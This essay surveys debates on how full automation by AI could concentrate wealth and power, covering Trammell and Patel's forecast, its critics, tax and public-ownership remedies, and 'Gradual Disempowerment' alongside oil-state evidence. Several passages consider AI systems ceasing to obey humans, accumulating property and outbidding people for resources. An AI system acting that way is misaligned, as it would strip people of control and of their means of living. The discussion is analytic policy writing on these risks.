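Suppose investments in machines then return 30 per cent a year, and two families start with equal fortunes. One reinvests half of its income and the other a third, so their fortunes grow by 15 and 10 per cent a year. After fifty years, the first family is nine times as rich as the second. The second is more than a hundred times richer than when it started, but a family that began with nothing and can no longer earn a wage still has nothing.

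Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If a quarter of the population shared everything equally and the rest had nothing, the coefficient would be 0.75. Trammell and Patel put the American coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and all wealth earned the same return, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

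They expect inequality to go higher still, because the kinds of wealth that would gain most from automation are the most concentrated. This is how American households' holdings of publicly traded shares were distributed in 2023:

| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of all holdings |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no stocks at all. Housing makes up about half of the assets of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house in Kansas City does not help produce robots. Small investors also have few chances to invest in new AI companies before they list on a stock exchange. Unlisted firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now.

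Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine imported equipment with cheap labour. A few might do well from oil or minerals, but natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income.

### Objections to the forecast

Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, and it makes little difference who owns the robots. He thinks Trammell and Patel are mainly worried about envy, since people judge their lives by comparison with others.

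Someone with no wages, savings or benefits could not buy even very cheap goods, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital*. He is replying to the investor Garry Tan, who trusts open markets to spread the gains from AI. Mowshowitz would be happy for someone else to own a galaxy if he and his family could live in comfort. When it comes to inequality, he worries that great wealth turns into power.

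The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes that labour's share of income would fall to zero. Unless machines become perfect substitutes for people, that would require capital to keep growing for ever, so one more machine would always have to be worth buying. AI hardware loses value quickly because better hardware keeps arriving. If it loses 30 per cent a year and savers want a 3 per cent return, each new machine must earn 33 per cent of its price a year, however many already exist. If a shortage of land pushed the return below that, capital would stop growing, perhaps with its share of income at 70 or 80 per cent.

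The point about land is a good one, but obsolescence seems a weaker obstacle. Old machines lose value when new ones get better or cheaper, but each dollar of savings then buys more productive capacity. Either way, Trammell and Patel's worry does not require a labour share of zero. If capital received 80 per cent of income and half the population owned almost none of it, incomes would still be far more unequal than today. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell wrote that people might still work under full automation, and even earn very high wages.

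Mowshowitz's main objection is to the forecast's assumption that humans will continue to own and control capital and enforce their property rights. He expects that if AI systems could own property, the ones that invested best would end up with nearly all of it. Thompson also finds it odd that such capable AI would still obey humans and the property law of 2025. If Mowshowitz and Thompson are right, today's investors could not count on keeping their fortunes, and a government might not be able to collect the taxes needed to support everyone else.

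### Three ways to support people without wages

Trammell and Patel recommend a worldwide tax on capital that takes a larger fraction of larger fortunes. They think democracies would find redistribution easier than today, because high pay would no longer be needed to encourage hard work. But capital can move to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5 per cent, that country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. At 100 per cent, this would take at most a year. Robot factories could also be built almost anywhere, because they would not need to be near skilled workers.

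Albrecht adds that a tax on capital income can hurt workers even if every country adopts it, because people may save less. Suppose output is √(capital × labour), there is one unit of labour, and savers insist on earning 5 per cent after tax. Without a tax, the economy builds up 100 units of capital and the wage is 5. With a 50 per cent tax, capital must earn 10 per cent before tax, so the economy keeps only 25 units and the wage falls to 2.5. Even if workers receive all 1.25 of the tax revenue, they end up with 3.75 instead of 5.

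This loss occurs only if workers still need the machines. If machines had become perfect substitutes for people, having fewer machines would not lower wages, though the tax would slow growth. A government that taxed capital heavily too early could therefore reduce pay, while one that waited might find that the capital had left or that its owners had become too powerful to tax. A flat consumption tax would not discourage saving, as Trammell and Patel acknowledged in January, but ownership would still become more concentrated.

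A universal income is a regular payment to everyone, whether they work or not. It needs a separate source of money, and the share of national income it would take depends on growth. Paying everybody half of today's average income would take half of national income now, a third if the economy were one and a half times as large, and 5 per cent if it were ten times as large. A tax on land and minerals, which nobody can move abroad, could just about raise that 5 per cent if it took nearly all the income from them. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a very small tax would be enough, provided people could still enforce it. Keeping everyone out of poverty is therefore much easier than stopping the largest fortunes from growing further ahead of the rest, but supporting people who lost their jobs before the economy had grown much would be expensive.

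Public ownership would give citizens a direct claim on profits. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 per cent public stake in the major AI companies. In July, Tilo (2026) reported in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* that most Americans thought AI firms should hand over half their stock. The stake would be worth about $7 trillion, or about $20,000 per American, and paying out 4 per cent of it each year would give each person about $800. That is too little to live on, although the stake would become more valuable if AI took over most work.

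Sanders compares his plan to the public funds of Norway and Alaska. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that finance such funds. One important difference is that engineers and future data centres, unlike oil fields, can go elsewhere. Governments could instead own the compute. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British member of parliament Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build the machines and share the wealth they create. This approach may suit countries with few large AI companies to buy into.

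| Remedy | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive capital tax | Cooperation between countries and reliable records of who owns what | Capital moves, or people save less |
| Universal income | A source of revenue and a lasting political commitment | A later government cuts the payments |
| Public ownership of compute | Money or legal power to acquire it, and managers who answer to the public | Officials keep the profits or use the compute to hold on to power |

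Trammell and Patel point out that state ownership would not require central planning, since AI managers could run competing businesses with publicly owned capital. But state ownership would give one institution control of the machines and everybody's income. All three remedies depend on the government remaining accountable to people even when it no longer needs their work.

### Christiano on whose purposes will count

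In 2014, Christiano claimed that human values might stop being the only purposeful force shaping the future. Asteroids and earthquakes also shape it, but not on purpose. A company such as PepsiCo pursues profit, but it consists of people and has to obey laws that people make. If machines managed the company, invested its money and designed its products, it might pursue profit in ways that no human cared about.

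People could try to supervise the machines, but if the machines were equivalent to seven trillion office workers, each of seven billion people would have to oversee the equivalent of a thousand workers. Christiano called this claim more speculative than his prediction about wages. He also thought governments were more likely to prevent this outcome, because they would have to give up less wealth to do so.

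Christiano's second claim was that the distribution of resources shortly after human-level AI arrives may last for a very long time. Who was rich a thousand years ago has little predictable effect on the world today, because heirs and hired managers have their own values and aims, governments tax fortunes, and most income goes to workers. Someone who owned 1 per cent of the world's capital would now receive only about 0.3 per cent of the world's income. If machines did all the work, the same person would receive about 1 per cent. They could also leave the fortune to a machine manager that shared their values exactly and never died. Patient owners could then keep their share indefinitely. Christiano considered this plausible but "very far from certain".

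Beren Millidge, whom *Gradual Disempowerment* cites, argues that owning capital does not preserve power during rapid technological growth. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. This history need not contradict Christiano, who also expected that influence might shift considerably during the transition, perhaps towards machines with values unlike ours. Ownership might change hands rapidly for a decade or two and then settle. In that case, decisions made during the transition would matter more than who is rich today.

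### Governments and firms that no longer need people

People can lose influence without anyone planning to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people both because people vote and choose what to buy, and because governments and firms depend on their work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Firms need employees, and they need customers, most of whom can afford their products only because they have jobs.

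AI could weaken all of these connections at about the same time. Firms that replaced their workers could spend the extra profits on lobbying against restrictions, and governments that relied on AI for policing would have less reason to fear protests. Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay prosperous but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people cannot meet their basic needs.

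They also explain why redistribution might not solve the problem. A government funded by its citizens' taxes depends on them. Redistribution would reverse this dependence by making citizens rely on government payments, which the government could, for instance, threaten to stop for people who joined a protest.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The intelligence curse* (2025) that governments build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax, and that firms treat engineers well because engineers can leave. If their money came from AI instead, neither governments nor firms would get a return on this spending. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies provided 11.5 per cent of it in the average rich country in 2022, and a large rise in that share would be a warning sign.

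Trammell and Patel think democracy could outlast the need for labour. They argue that people can have power because they can cause destruction, not only because production needs them, and that AI may give many people the means to do great harm, for example by engineering biological weapons. Kulveit replied in the comments on their essay that biological weapons threaten human beings much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. A government that feared its citizens would also have a reason to watch them closely or reduce their numbers. His reply is persuasive, and a democracy that relied on its citizens' ability to kill one another would be unpleasant even if it lasted.

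### States that live on oil

Drago and Laine compare an AI-funded government to one that lives on oil revenue, which political scientists call a rentier state. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, counts hundreds of papers since 2001 on whether resource wealth harms government. Ross's earlier review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

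Other researchers are less convinced that oil is to blame. According to NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that depending on natural resources does not prevent countries from becoming democratic. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte argue that conflict and bad institutions make a country dependent on its resources, rather than the reverse. For example, war can drive out factories while the oil remains.

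Countries with similar oil wealth have also treated their people very differently. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, each had a single autocratic ruler for decades, and both received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain generous welfare in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies by their rulers' fear of revolt, a fear that AI policing might remove.

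Norway is the best-known country to have stayed accountable. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a free press, long before it found oil. Its public fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided this. One reader of *The intelligence curse*, which uses both Norway and Congo as examples, objected that the two differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference. That is fair, but the study of many countries is better evidence than a comparison of any two.

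This is encouraging for today's democracies, but oil states are an incomplete test. Norway gets only about 30 per cent of its government revenue from oil, so it still relies on taxpayers. Even the worst oil dictatorship needs human soldiers and officials, who might change sides. Oil also runs out, which gives governments a reason to educate people for other work, whereas AI would keep improving. Strong institutions can survive a large government income that depends little on citizens' work, but no country has tested whether they can survive when the government needs almost nothing from its citizens.

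### Why a slow takeoff could help or hurt

A slow takeoff would give workers time to save, and governments time to set up public funds and agree on common taxes. In a fast takeoff, whoever controlled the best AI systems might make the important decisions before a parliament could meet. If Christiano is right about permanence, those decisions could be very hard to reverse.

A gradual loss of bargaining power is easy to miss because people may be getting richer as it happens. In Trammell's small model, as the number of machines per worker grows from one to 10,000, the wage rises fiftyfold, while the share of output that would be lost in a general strike falls from 75 per cent to 2 per cent. If the number of machines tripled every year, this would take less than nine years, and workers would get their largest pay rises at about the time their strikes came to have little effect on output.

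Each step could also look sensible. A tax office replaces its clerks because software makes fewer mistakes, and a police force buys patrol drones because they cost less than officers. Ministers then start to follow AI advice because it is usually right. None of these decisions takes away anyone's vote. A country that refused to make them could fall behind its rivals, so Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps unless countries coordinate.

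This kind of drift is not inevitable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Over twenty years, a war, a financial crash or a popular revolt against data centres could interrupt that progress, and voters might use the delay to change course.

People would have the most bargaining power early in a slow takeoff, when they had the least evidence that they needed to use it. Oman's rulers granted welfare when they feared a revolt, but a ruler who no longer feared one could take it back. Cash payments alone would therefore be a poor thing to bargain for. Voters could also insist that humans keep command of the police and the army. This would reduce output only slightly, and it would keep one of the checks that Kulveit and colleagues describe, as long as officers were free to reject their AI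 systems' recommendations.
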